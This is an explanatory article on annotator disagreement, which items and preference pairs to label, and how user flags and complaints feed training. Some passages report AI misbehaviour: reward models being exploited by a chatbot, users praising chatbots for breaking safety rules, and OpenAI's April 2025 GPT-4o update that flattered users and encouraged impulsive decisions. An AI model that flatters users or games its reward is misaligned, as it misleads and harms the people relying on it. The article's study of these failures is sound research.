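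The gains can't all come from a better use of disagreement. The anchor labels came from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges, so the anchored models learned from a source of opinion that the others didn't have. Those labels also don't measure how much people's views of an answer vary, because no group of people rated the answers against the two bars. Without anchors, adding a variance made little difference to accuracy.

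The comparison between soft and majority labels is cleaner, since only the labels differ. Models trained on soft labels scored 4.2 percentage points lower on MultiPref, 1.7 higher on HelpSteer3 and about the same on PersonalLLM. Their probabilities were usually more realistic, and they may also have been harder to exploit. When Fang and colleagues used the reward models to train a small chatbot, the majority-label model and the mean-and-variance model without anchors soon led it towards answers that scored well without being better. The soft-label model stayed reliable for longer. However, the researchers judged the chatbot's answers with another reward model, which also gives each answer a single score.

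## Whether disputed items are worth labelling and keeping

Soft labels let a model learn from a 3–2 split, but most projects still store one label per item. These projects must decide whether to train on comments like B or discard them, and whether to collect the next vote on them or on other items. Several teams have tested these choices directly, and their results for ordinary classifiers mostly go against the claim that models learn more from disputed items than from agreed ones.

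### Training with and without disputed items

Leonardelli and colleagues ran the best-controlled test, because they kept the training sets the same size. From their collection, they drew 900 tweets on which annotators agreed unanimously, 900 on which they split 4–1 and 900 on which they split 3–2. Each set covered the collection's three topics equally, and half its tweets had the majority label "offensive". They trained BERT on majority labels from each set and from combinations of sets, then tested it on other tweets from all three levels of agreement.

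| Training tweets | Number | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 900 | 0.746 |
| 4–1 | 900 | 0.734 |
| 3–2 | 900 | 0.639 |
| Unanimous and 4–1 | 1,800 | 0.755 |
| Unanimous and 3–2 | 1,800 | 0.723 |
| All three | 2,700 | 0.745 |

The 3–2 tweets were much less useful than the others. Adding 900 of them, which took 4,500 human judgements to label, to the unanimous tweets lowered the classifier's score. A model trained only on an older abuse dataset scored 0.667, higher than one trained only on the 3–2 tweets. The 4–1 tweets are also disputed, but they were nearly as useful as the unanimous ones. The three groups ranked in the same order when the team trained on two topics and tested on the third.

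A training set of 3–2 items with hard labels is noisy even if every annotator was careful, because each label was decided by a margin of one vote. Suppose 60% of readers would give a comment the same label. If five annotators split 3–2 on it, their majority label matches that of most readers only 60% of the time, which is no better than asking one person. A 4–1 label has a margin of three votes and matches 77% of the time, and a unanimous label matches 88% of the time.

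The majority labels on disputed tweets still contain something a classifier can learn. When Leonardelli and colleagues replaced the labels on the 3–2 tweets with coin flips, the score for those tweets alone fell from 0.639 to 0.505, and the score for the unanimous and 3–2 tweets together fell from 0.723 to 0.684. But these labels contain less useful information than other labels do, and the classifier was given no indication of which labels were less reliable. The team didn't try soft labels, which would have provided that information.

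Earlier studies that Leonardelli and colleagues cite also suggest that training on disputed items can make classifiers worse. Jamison and Gurevych (2015) improved classifiers on four of five tasks by filtering out items with low agreement. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2014) found that including hard cases in the training data made a model worse at classifying easy ones.

#### A milder result with experts

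Crowdworkers judging tweets might be a special case. *A Petri Dish for Histopathology Image Analysis* (Wei, Suriawinata and colleagues, 2021) used specialists. Seven pathologists each classified 3,152 images of colon growths as either a usually benign type or a precancerous one. Pairs of pathologists agreed on 73% of images on average, and about 17% of the images split the group 4–3. The team trained a small image classifier on the majority labels and tested it on 977 images. The scores below are AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random precancerous image above a random benign one.

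| Training images | AUC |
|---|---|
| 7–0 only | 79.9% |
| 6–1 only | 83.1% |
| 7–0 and 6–1 | 84.6% |
| All except 4–3 | 85.1% |
| All | 84.5% |

Dropping the images on which annotators split 4–3 raised the score by 0.6 points. Scores varied by about a point between training runs, so this gain could easily be chance. Keeping only the images with unanimous labels lowered the score by 4.6 points, which is clearly more than chance.

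Training on only the 6–1 images also gave better results than training on only the unanimous ones. Unanimous images may be so typical of their category that they show little about where the boundary lies. But Wei and colleagues didn't make these sets the same size, so the number of images could explain some of the difference. They also reported the best few test scores from each training run, which inflates every result in the table.

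My best reading of the two experiments would be too strong if it treated "disputed" as one category.

Items with one dissenter were about as useful as unanimous ones, or more useful. Items with a nearly even split did harm in one experiment and made no clear difference in the other, although seven specialists had spent time labelling each 4–3 image. All of these choices mattered less than the model's starting point. When Wei and colleagues started from a network already trained on everyday photographs, the score with all images rose from 84.5% to 92.7%.

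### Disputed items in the test set

Test labels also come from annotators' votes, so disagreement affects how high a model can score. Leonardelli and colleagues' best classifier without extra data had an F1 of 0.860 on test tweets with unanimous votes, 0.768 on those with 4–1 votes and 0.574 on those with 3–2 votes. The last score is low partly because the test labels are unreliable, so it doesn't show that the classifier could have learned much more.

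Training on tweets that annotators split 3–2 on barely helped with other 3–2 tweets. It gave an F1 of 0.567 on them, compared with 0.552 from training on the same number of unanimous tweets. Training on twice as many tweets, half unanimous and half 4–1, gave 0.574.

Leonardelli and colleagues want more ambiguous items in test sets, because easy tests can make systems look better than they are. In OffensEval 2020, a competition to detect offensive tweets, most entries scored above 0.90. The team had five crowdworkers relabel 1,173 of the test tweets, and only 10% of these tweets split the workers 3–2. Across 81 entries, the average F1 was 0.915 on the unanimous tweets and 0.656 on the 3–2 tweets. But the competition's share of ambiguous tweets was fairly realistic. The team estimates that about 12% of the 400,000 tweets in its own original collection would split annotators 3–2.

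Making a test harder can also make it less reliable. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used an algorithm that removes the test items a chosen model finds easy, and tried it with 18 models on four datasets. On one set of inference pairs, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Guessing would give about 33%.

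A disproportionate number of the items left after filtering had low annotator agreement, and the ranking of the models changed with the choice of filtering model. A ranking that depends on labels decided by 3–2 votes depends partly on which five people voted. Test sets with many disputed items therefore need either more votes per item or a score that compares predictions with the spread of votes.

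### Where models make their errors

Models make more errors on disputed items, which may be a good reason to label more of them. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments were sexist. The annotators split 2–1 on 34% of the comments. Bazaid and Zubiaga then tested two Arabic language models trained on the majority labels, along with GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model that they prompted but did not train. The models were wrong on 30–45% of the disputed comments and 9–23% of the unanimous ones.

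When annotators split 2–1 on a comment, though, one of the three also disagrees with the majority label. Many of the models' errors on these comments may be cases where the model agrees with the outvoted annotator. For example, Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 19 misclassified comments that made derogatory generalisations about women but had the majority label "not sexist". On 14 of them, one annotator had voted "sexist". Adding more majority labels of the same kind can't remove errors like these, because another three annotators might well have given the opposite label.

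The errors on unanimous comments look more useful for training. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged 35 comments containing religious or modesty advice that both trained models got right, and all three annotators had labelled 23 of those not sexist. The trained models missed 73 sexist comments that GPT-5.6 Terra caught, and all three annotators had labelled 35 of those sexist. When a model disagrees with all three annotators, the label gives a clear correction. A single researcher sorted the errors into types, but the vote counts don't depend on that sorting.

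Bazaid and Zubiaga also trained their Arabic models on soft labels. This brought predictions closer to the annotators' votes on disputed comments in seven of eight comparisons, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six of eight. The models didn't clearly get better or worse at predicting the majority label. Training on soft labels seems to have made predictions less extreme in general, on disputed and unanimous comments alike.

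#### Finding disputed items before paying for them

A team that wants to spend its budget on disputed items has to find them first. Bazaid and Zubiaga measured how well their models ranked disputed comments above unanimous ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best trained model reached 0.672, and a baseline based only on which words a comment contained reached up to 0.600. GPT-5.6 Terra did no better than that baseline on most of the test sets. Some models also predicted far too much disagreement. One trained on soft labels marked 56% of the Egyptian comments as disputed, when 25% were.

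Leonardelli and colleagues similarly found in 2021 that BERT performed poorly at separating ambiguous tweets from clear ones. This is a problem for active learning. Baumler and colleagues' method, for instance, relies on predicting how much annotators will disagree, so it will often pick the wrong comments if those predictions are poor.

A small number of votes is also only a rough guide to how much speakers disagree. If 80% of speakers agree about a comment, three randomly chosen annotators will split on it 48% of the time. Many of the comments that Bazaid and Zubiaga count as disputed may therefore divide their wider audience only slightly.

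### More votes or more items

Suppose the news site can collect 3,000 votes and stores one label per comment. It could label 3,000 comments once each or 1,000 comments three times each. A crude measure of what the filter can learn is the number of right labels minus the number of wrong ones, which assumes that each wrong label cancels out one right label on a similar comment.

| Readers who agree | 3,000 comments, one vote each | 1,000 comments, three votes each |
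|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,700 right − 300 wrong = 2,400 | 972 right − 28 wrong = 944 |
| 60% | 1,800 right − 1,200 wrong = 600 | 648 right − 352 wrong = 296 |

By this measure, the site should label more comments in both cases. Three votes make each label more accurate, but not by enough to make up for having a third as many comments. The table also shows that, with one vote each, 3,000 disputed comments on which 60% of readers agree are worth a quarter as much as 3,000 on which 90% agree.

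Collecting three votes per comment can be the better choice if the comments themselves cost money. If finding and preparing a comment costs as much as *c* votes, the site can afford 3,000 / (1 + *c*) comments with one vote each or 3,000 / (3 + *c*) with three. Three votes are better when *c* is above about 3 for 60–40 comments and about 10 for 90–10 comments. Comments on a news site are nearly free, so one vote each is usually enough for training. Medical images are expensive to obtain, scan and clear for release, so it makes more sense to collect several opinions on each.

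The site could also buy extra votes only where they might change the label. Leonardelli and colleagues cite Sheng and colleagues (2008) for the idea of repeating labels on targeted items. In a simple version, two annotators label each comment, and a third votes only if they disagree. This gives the same labels as three votes on every comment, because two matching votes are already a majority. It takes an average of 2.18 votes per comment when 90% of readers agree and 2.48 when 60% do.

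But the deciding vote on a 60–40 comment matches the larger side only 60% of the time, just as a first vote on a new comment would. The site has paid for three votes and got a label no more reliable than a single vote. This also supports Liu and colleagues' decision not to buy a third label for their inference pairs.

Adding more items also eventually stops helping. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, a network trained from scratch reached an AUC of 67.4% with 100 images per category, 73.6% with 200, 79.3% with 400 and 84.5% with the full training set. A network already trained on photographs reached 83.7%, 89.3% and 92.4% at the same three sizes, then gained only 0.3 points from the remaining images. Another few hundred similar images would probably have helped that network very little, whether or not the pathologists agreed on them.

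The calculation above also assumes that the site needs only the majority label. Measuring how divided readers are on each comment takes more votes, as in Korn and Welty's simulations.

### Close calls or clear winners in preference data

Two papers from 2026 give nearly opposite advice on which preference pairs to label. Zhao and Jun recommend pairs whose winner is still unclear, which tend to contain answers of similar quality. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, got better chatbots by pairing answers that differ greatly in quality.

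#### The case for close calls

Zhao and Jun's practical method keeps a range of plausible values for each pair's lead. It gives each pair a priority equal to half the range's width minus the distance between the range's midpoint and zero. The next label goes to the pair with the highest priority.

| Plausible leads | Half the width | Midpoint's distance from zero | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
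| −0.2 to 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| −2 to 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

The first two pairs come from the earlier example. The third pair comes before the second, even though the second looks more like a tie, because much less is known about the third. So the method doesn't favour ties as such.

Zhao and Jun prove that this can save many labels. The number of votes needed to identify a winner grows roughly with the inverse square of the lead. If 99 of 100 unrelated pairs have a lead of 1 point and one has a lead of 0.1, the close pair needs about 100 times as many votes as each of the others. If a clear pair needs *v* votes, a method that spreads votes evenly until every winner is known uses about 100 × 100*v* = 10,000*v*. A method that stops voting on each pair once its winner is clear uses 99*v* + 100*v* = 199*v*.

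They tested the method on Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless answers. They trained only a simple scoring layer on top of a fixed language model, adding 50 labels at a time, and averaged the results over 50 runs. Their method predicted the preferred answer in new pairs more accurately than random selection and four other strategies. They also used the reward models to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts, with two larger reward models as judges. Their method also scored higher than every alternative in this test, though some differences were within the margin of error.

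Another of their experiments tested a common strategy that always labels the closest call, meaning the pair with the smallest estimated lead. On artificial data with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, this strategy did significantly worse than every other method, including random selection. The hard pairs all tested the same feature, so the strategy kept collecting labels about that feature and too few about the rest.

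#### The case for clear winners

Melikidze and colleagues had 30 language models answer each of about 60,000 prompts. A set of small reward models estimated how good each answer was and how uncertain that estimate was. A selection rule then picked two answers per prompt, and a large language model, Qwen 3 235B, scored both from 1 to 5 on qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. The answer with the higher average score became the preferred one.

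The team used the resulting pairs to train a standard reward model and, separately, a chatbot. The chatbot was trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. The table shows the improvement over the same starting model. The chatbot column averages four benchmarks, covering maths, following instructions, truthfulness and general chat quality.

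| How the rule picked two answers | Average scores of preferred and rejected answers | Chatbot gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.5 and 3.6 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 3.7 and 3.2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers likely to be best | 4.9 and 4.6 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Likely best and likely worst | 4.8 and 2.0 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap | 4.7 and 2.1 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

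For chatbots, the two rules that selected pairs with large gaps did much better than the others. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs produced a better chatbot than training on 60,000 random ones. Much of the lead comes from the general chat benchmark. Without it, the average gain is 0.083 for the best-and-worst rule, 0.036 for random pairs and 0.016 for the most uncertain pairs.

The poor result for uncertain pairs has more than one possible cause. The rule that selected them mostly picked answers from small, older models, whose quality was hard to predict, so even the preferred answers were mediocre. A chatbot trained to imitate mediocre answers won't improve much, however informative the comparisons are. The rule that paired two strong answers is better evidence that close comparisons don't help much, because its preferred answers were excellent and the chatbot still gained little.

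The reward model results are much less clear. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as noise, so the most uncertain pairs did about as well as random ones. The large-gap rules seem to do better, but when the team repeated the selection with five random seeds, the rules' gains averaged 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the single result for random pairs. The chatbot gains held up much better, at 0.114 and 0.101. Pairing two strong answers was the only approach in the table clearly worse than random for reward models.

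The training method also matters. Random pairs and pairs of strong answers did much better with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, than with DPO itself, but they needed large datasets. The large-gap rules were still among the best and needed far fewer pairs.

#### Why both can be right

Zhao and Jun want a reward model that orders every pair correctly, so they count a mistake on a close pair as heavily as one on a lopsided pair. For a chatbot, the size of the mistake matters. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) uses the standard post-training objective, the average score of the chatbot's answers minus a penalty for drifting from the original model.

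Suppose a chatbot can give two answers to a prompt and at first gives each half the time. If the better answer's true lead is *d* points and the penalty has a weight of 1, the best chatbot gives that answer with probability *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)). A chatbot that learned the right size of lead but the wrong winner would give the worse answer with that probability. This mistake lowers the objective by *d*(2*p* − 1) points, which is 0.005 points for a lead of 0.1 and 1.5 points, about 300 times as much, for a lead of 2. In the example with 100 pairs, Zhao and Jun's method uses half its votes on the one pair where a mistake would hardly matter to a chatbot's users.

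DPO also learns faster from clear winners at first. As with a reward model, the strength of each adjustment is one minus the probability that the model currently gives to the annotator's choice. Before training, that probability is 0.5 for every pair. If a share *p* of annotators prefer answer 1, the average adjustment towards it is 0.5*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.5. This is 0.45 when 95% prefer answer 1, 0.1 when 60% do, and zero at a tie. As the model learns the clear cases, their adjustments shrink and closer pairs become relatively more useful. This may be why a few thousand large-gap pairs worked so well.

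No experiment has directly compared Zhao and Jun's rule with Melikidze and colleagues' rule of looking for large gaps. The two papers also used different pools of answers. Melikidze and colleagues had 30 models of very different quality, so they could easily find one good and one bad answer to the same prompt, whereas Zhao and Jun chose among pairs that already existed.

Neither paper measured disagreement among people. Zhao and Jun's dataset has one fixed label per pair, and Melikidze and colleagues used a single model as judge. Both papers use "uncertain" to describe the reward model's estimates. The judge matched human preferences only 63% of the time on one benchmark of chatbot answers, so it is also an imperfect substitute for people. People probably agree more often when one answer is much better, so the large-gap results are indirect evidence against favouring disputed pairs when training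 a chatbot. They provide little evidence about pairs on which people hold strong and opposite preferences, because a single judge can't produce that disagreement.

Han and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require choosing between close and lopsided pairs in advance. It generates many answers per prompt, which takes few resources, and then picks the comparisons expected to improve the final chatbot most. It favours comparisons that reduce uncertainty about things that affect which answers the chatbot should give. They prove upper and lower bounds on how far a DPO-trained chatbot will fall short of the best possible one, and both bounds depend on the choice of pairs through the same measure of information. In their tests on film reviews and Anthropic's dataset, the method reached the same quality as common selection rules with fewer labels.

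## Cases that people flag

Every selection rule in those experiments chose from items the researchers already had. People who flag cases can add ones that no rule would have picked. Comment C, about "pigeons" moving into a building, was found only because a reader who knew the slur reported it. But readers and users notice some faults far more readily than others, which skews any training set built from their reports.

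### Kinds of flag

Annotators can flag an item while labelling it if the form has an "unsure" or "skip" button. They may press it because the item is unclear or because they don't know enough to judge it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had annotators check whether revised answers to hard programming, maths and logic questions had fixed a known error. The annotators marked the subject as unfamiliar on 16 of 110 answers. Someone with the right training could judge those answers, but nobody could interpret a reply like "Not after what the second one did, though" without the post above it. A project that drops all flagged items without asking why they were flagged keeps the ones its annotators found easiest, which makes its agreement scores look better.

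Users of a finished product can usually click a thumbs-down or file a report. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) watched 13 eBay users try a prototype feedback tool. Participants readily used the thumbs for an unhelpful answer, but when the scenario involved possible harm, some skipped the thumbs and searched the menus for a way to report it. They also disagreed about whether a vote applied to the text on the screen or to the whole feature. A team that reads only its thumbs data could miss some of the most serious complaints. The menus of reasons that follow a thumbs-down can also leave these out. In the products that Frik and colleagues inspected, the menus always covered problems such as inaccuracy, but only sometimes harm, bias or offensive content.

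Many more users type what is wrong in their next message than click a feedback button. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed nine weeks of conversations between 372 Google developers and a coding assistant. The developers clicked thumbs up or down on about 0.6% of turns, whereas a language model found positive or negative sentiment in about 8%, most of it negative. The model's labels matched those of two human raters on 75% of a sample. A typed complaint often includes the correction, but software has to detect the complaint first, and other text in the message can cause errors. The sentiment model kept mistaking pasted error logs for anger until the team removed them.

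An expert tester who has spent days with a new model may feel that something is off without being able to point to a wrong answer. This is the vaguest kind of flag, but it can be about a pattern across many conversations that would each pass inspection alone.

### From a complaint to a change

A thumbs-down doesn't include the right answer, so somebody has to work out what went wrong. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA did this for an internal chatbot that serves more than 30,000 employees. In its first three months, staff gave the chatbot 729 thumbs-up and 495 thumbs-down.

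1. Intake. The system stored each vote with the question, the answer and a record of the steps in between, such as which of seven specialised components had handled the question.
2. Grouping. The team sorted complaints by the step that seemed to have failed. In 26 cases, the question had gone to the wrong component.
3. Checking. People read 250 of the complaints to see whether the chatbot had garbled the question when rewording it for a search. They found ten candidates and kept four.
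4. Cause. One employee had asked about the "RESS planning team". The chatbot took this to mean "Resource Planning", but RESS stands for "Real Estate & Site Services".
5. Action. The team used the four confirmed examples to generate 5,000 synthetic ones and trained a smaller model on them.

The new model reworded 77.5% of test questions correctly, compared with 73.8% for the larger model it replaced. But the test questions were synthetic too and came from the same four examples, so the result doesn't show that employees had less to complain about. Retraining the component that directs questions left its accuracy at 96%, though the new version was much smaller and about three times as fast. Neither change addressed the other 91.5% of the complaints. The case is useful because it shows how much work it takes to turn a flag into a training example, and how few flags become one.

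Finding the cause of a mistake is harder when an AI agent carries out a long series of steps, since the user may notice the mistake only well after it happened. *SIRCA* (2026) presents a method that starts from the user's complaint, records what was wrong and what the user expected, marks the steps where the error shows, and then looks for its origin. Sometimes the origin has little to do with the model's judgement. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) covers a public tool that comments on research papers, where users voted on about 2.5% of the comments. Of the comments they voted down, 71% were false alarms, nitpicks or unreasonable requests for detail, but another 6% came from errors in reading the paper's text, which more training on what makes a good comment wouldn't fix.

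The remedy depends on the cause. Suppose an editor at the news site confirms that comment C uses a slur. Changing that one label would do little, so the editor searches the archive for "pigeons" and asks people who know both uses of the word to label the results, including the comments about real birds. The editor adds some of the new labels to the training data and holds others back to test whether the next version can tell the two uses apart. The site also adds an example to the annotators' guidelines. If people dispute the new labels, the site can send them to adjudication. A report about comment B, the jibe at city hall, may lead to no action if the site's policy allows insults aimed at officials. The outcome is still worth recording, because a filter trained on a database of only successful complaints would learn to treat every complaint as correct.

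### Which faults people notice

In a made-up example, a chatbot gives 100,000 answers, of which 600 have obvious faults and 400 have subtle ones. Users flag 20% of the answers with obvious faults, 1% of those with subtle faults and, by mistake or out of annoyance, 0.1% of the sound answers.

| Answers | Number | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious fault | 600 | 20% | 120 |
| Subtle fault | 400 | 1% | 4 |
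| Sound | 99,000 | 0.1% | 99 |
| Total | 100,000 | 0.22% | 223 |

Of the 223 flags, 124 (56%) point to real faults. Only 1% of all answers are faulty, so checking flagged answers finds faults much more efficiently than checking answers at random. But subtle faults make up 40% of all faults and only 3% of those that users correctly flag. The absence of a flag is also weak evidence that an answer is correct, because 0.88% of unflagged answers are faulty.

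The number of flags is a poor measure of progress for the same reason. If retraining the chatbot removed all 600 obvious faults, the developers could expect about 104 flags on the next 100,000 answers, compared with 109 if it only made those faults harder to see. Chance moves such counts by about ten either way, so the developers couldn't tell from the number of flags whether the chatbot had 400 faults or 1,000.

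Users sometimes rate faulty responses highly instead of flagging them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a classifier to find conversations in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude risked distorting users' beliefs or value judgements, or in which users handed it decisions that should rest on their own values. In a sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, these got a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was also above average where a user seemed to have adopted a false belief. But it was well below average where users had already acted on the chatbot's judgement against their own values, and many of those conversations contained signs of regret. Users seem to have objected once they could see the harm. However, the users who leave ratings are self-selected, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer.

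#### Checking what nobody flagged

Developers can correct for this by also checking a random sample of unflagged answers. In the example, checking 1,000 of them would find about nine faults, four of them subtle. The 223 flagged answers contain the same number of subtle faults, so the random sample takes more than four times as many checks to find as many. Each checked answer stands for about 100 unchecked ones, so four subtle faults in the sample suggest about 400 in total. This estimate is rough because it is based on so few cases, and another sample could easily contain two or seven subtle faults.

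*PINSIEVE* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that works this way. A model scores posts for low quality. Posts that score above a threshold go to human reviewers, and the rest pass automatically, apart from a sample that people audit. The system records how likely each audited post was to be sampled, so the team can weight the results as in the calculation above.

Gao and colleagues also tested several ways of choosing posts for retraining. Training on the model's errors, the kind of case people flag, worked far worse than training on random posts. They measured how well each retrained model ranked bad posts above good ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Training on randomly chosen posts gave 0.585, training on posts that the model was unsure about gave 0.589, and training on its errors gave 0.072.

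They attribute the collapse to overfitting on distorted labels. In a set containing only a model's errors, every low-scoring post is a bad one that it missed, and every high-scoring post is a good one that it wrongly stopped. A model can fit that set by reversing its own ranking. The retrained model seems to have partly done this, since the half of posts that it scored lowest contained 72% of the bad ones, compared with the 50% expected from a random ranking.

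Training on a controlled mixture of representative, uncertain and recent posts worked better than training on random posts alone. The mixture kept the share of bad posts and the spread of scores close to those in normal traffic. Over six monthly updates, passing the lowest-scoring half of posts would have missed an average of 13.3% of the bad ones, compared with 17.7% after training on random posts. But in the earlier comparison, a hybrid set gave 0.533, less than random posts did. Adding a controlled share of uncertain posts to ordinary ones may help, but the recent posts could also explain the gain.

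#### False and organised reports

Some flags are attempts to influence the system. If a group of users in the example together reported 200 sound answers, the share of flags that point to real faults would fall from 56% to 29%. On the news site, the mayor's supporters could report every comment that mocks city hall. A filter trained on those reports would learn to label criticism of the mayor as toxic.

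Praise can mislead in the same way. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) examined conversations from a site where people compare chatbots. Many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get a chatbot to break its safety rules, and the users praised it for doing so.

Simple defences have drawbacks. The site could require several reports before reviewing a comment, but an organised group can easily supply them, and comment C, with only one report, would not be reviewed. The rule would rarely work for a chatbot, because usually only one person sees each answer. The site could instead give less weight to reports from people whose past reports its reviewers rejected. But if the reviewers don't know the slur, they will reject a correct report about "pigeons", and that reader's next report will count for less. Dawid and Skene's model likewise gives too little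 weight to annotators from a minority.

### Do complaints make good training data?

Liu and colleagues found that the complaints users typed to chatbots were too noisy to be a reliable source of training data, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such complaints are very useful and that the usual tests fail to show this.

Liu and colleagues came close to testing directly whether models learn more from flagged cases than from ordinary ones. They used a language model to find prompts whose answers had drawn a complaint, and had a stronger chatbot, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to them. In one version they gave it only the prompt, and in another they also gave it the old answer and the complaint. For comparison, it wrote new answers to randomly chosen prompts. They then trained two small chatbots, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations of each kind. The table shows the results for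 conversations from WildChat, a collection of everyday requests. MT-Bench has short questions, and WildBench has longer and more complex ones.

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, with answers that use the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

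Prompts that drew complaints were no better than random ones overall. Using the content of the complaints improved results on short questions but worsened them on long ones, by a large margin for Mistral. The pattern was similar on the other dataset, except that the complaints made no difference to Mistral's score on short questions.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a complaint often contains a wish that the user left out of the original request. A chatbot trained on such cases learns to guess at unstated wishes, which is unhelpful when the instructions are already complete. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Training on that exchange would teach a chatbot to give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them. In their data, a model classified 52% of complaints as personal in this way or as otherwise not applying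 to everyone with the same question.

The test also had a weakness that probably made complaints look less useful than they are. When Liu and colleagues checked their method of finding feedback against full conversations that people had annotated, only 61% of the messages it picked out were feedback, and it missed nearly two thirds of the actual feedback. Many of the messages treated as complaints in the training data may therefore have been ordinary follow-up questions.

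#### Using the complaint to revise the answer

Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked chatbots to improve a faulty answer, with or without the user's complaint, and checked how often the new version fixed the fault. They did no training. In part of the study, they planted the faults themselves, for example by swapping cause and effect, so they knew what a correct revision should contain. They also varied how much the complaint explained, using a smaller sample for the two middle rows of the table.

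| What the chatbot was told | Large model fixed the fault | Small model fixed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the fault | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What was wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Even just saying "that's wrong", which gives the chatbot about as much information as a thumbs-down, helped a little. An explanation helped much more, especially for the small model, which could find fewer of the faults by itself.

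On 1,000 complaints from real conversations, using the complaint in the revision raised the share of issues fixed from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. Yet when another language model judged which of the two revisions was better, it often chose the one written without the complaint. When only the revision that used the complaint fixed the issue, the judge chose it in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that model judges undervalue user feedback because they miss the same faults that chatbots miss. Liu and colleagues also used models to score their results, which could partly explain their disappointing findings.

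The human checks support this conclusion much better for planted faults than for real complaints. A language model judged whether each revision had fixed the issue, and its agreement with people had a kappa of 0.81 on planted faults but only 0.24 on 63 revisions from real conversations. If the model and the people had each judged 80% of the issues fixed, a kappa of 0.24 would still mean they agreed on 76% of cases. Random errors at that rate would tend to shrink the gap between 70% and 89% rather than create it.

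An error that favored one side could create it, though. The model that checked the revisions was shown the complaint, so it may have credited any revision that visibly responded to it, even if the response was wrong. The 34% and 54% are even less certain, because they depend on the checker being right about which revision fixed the issue. If it was wrong, the judge's preference for the other revision may have been justified. With planted faults, where the checker was reliable, the judge chose correctly in 54.6% of cases for the large model and 80.9% for the small one. The blind spot therefore exists, but it is probably smaller than the figures for real conversations suggest.

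The studies also measure different things. A complaint can be very useful for fixing one answer but do little to improve a chatbot's later answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training, but didn't test this.

#### A training method that worked

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, did test it, using 14,000 WildChat conversations. Their method has the chatbot reread its answer after seeing the user's next message. For each word or part of a word in the answer, they compare the probability the chatbot gave it before seeing the message with the probability it gives afterwards. Training then makes the word more likely if the probability rose and less likely if it fell.

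In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The chatbot answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. Suppose the chatbot first gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.6, but gives it only 0.1 when the complaint is in its input. The training signal for the comma is the logarithm of 0.1 / 0.6, about −1.8, so training makes the comma less likely. The probability of "YES" is nearly the same with the complaint as without it, so training hardly changes it. Training on the complaint corrects the part of the answer that was wrong, and no human has to write a better answer.

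Qwen3-8B, a small open model, improved on every benchmark the researchers tried. Its score for following precise instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%, and its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from 62.5% to 63.3%. These gains are small, but a program can check the answers to both tests, so a judge's errors can't explain them. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on a test of general chat quality and lost 1.2 on hard maths and coding prompts. The researchers trained on all follow-up messages, not only those containing a complaint. Their results are therefore good evidence that ordinary conversations contain usable corrections, but they don't show that complaints are more useful for training than other follow-ups.

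### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong when the company used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

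ChatGPT's training combines several rewards, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. One update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

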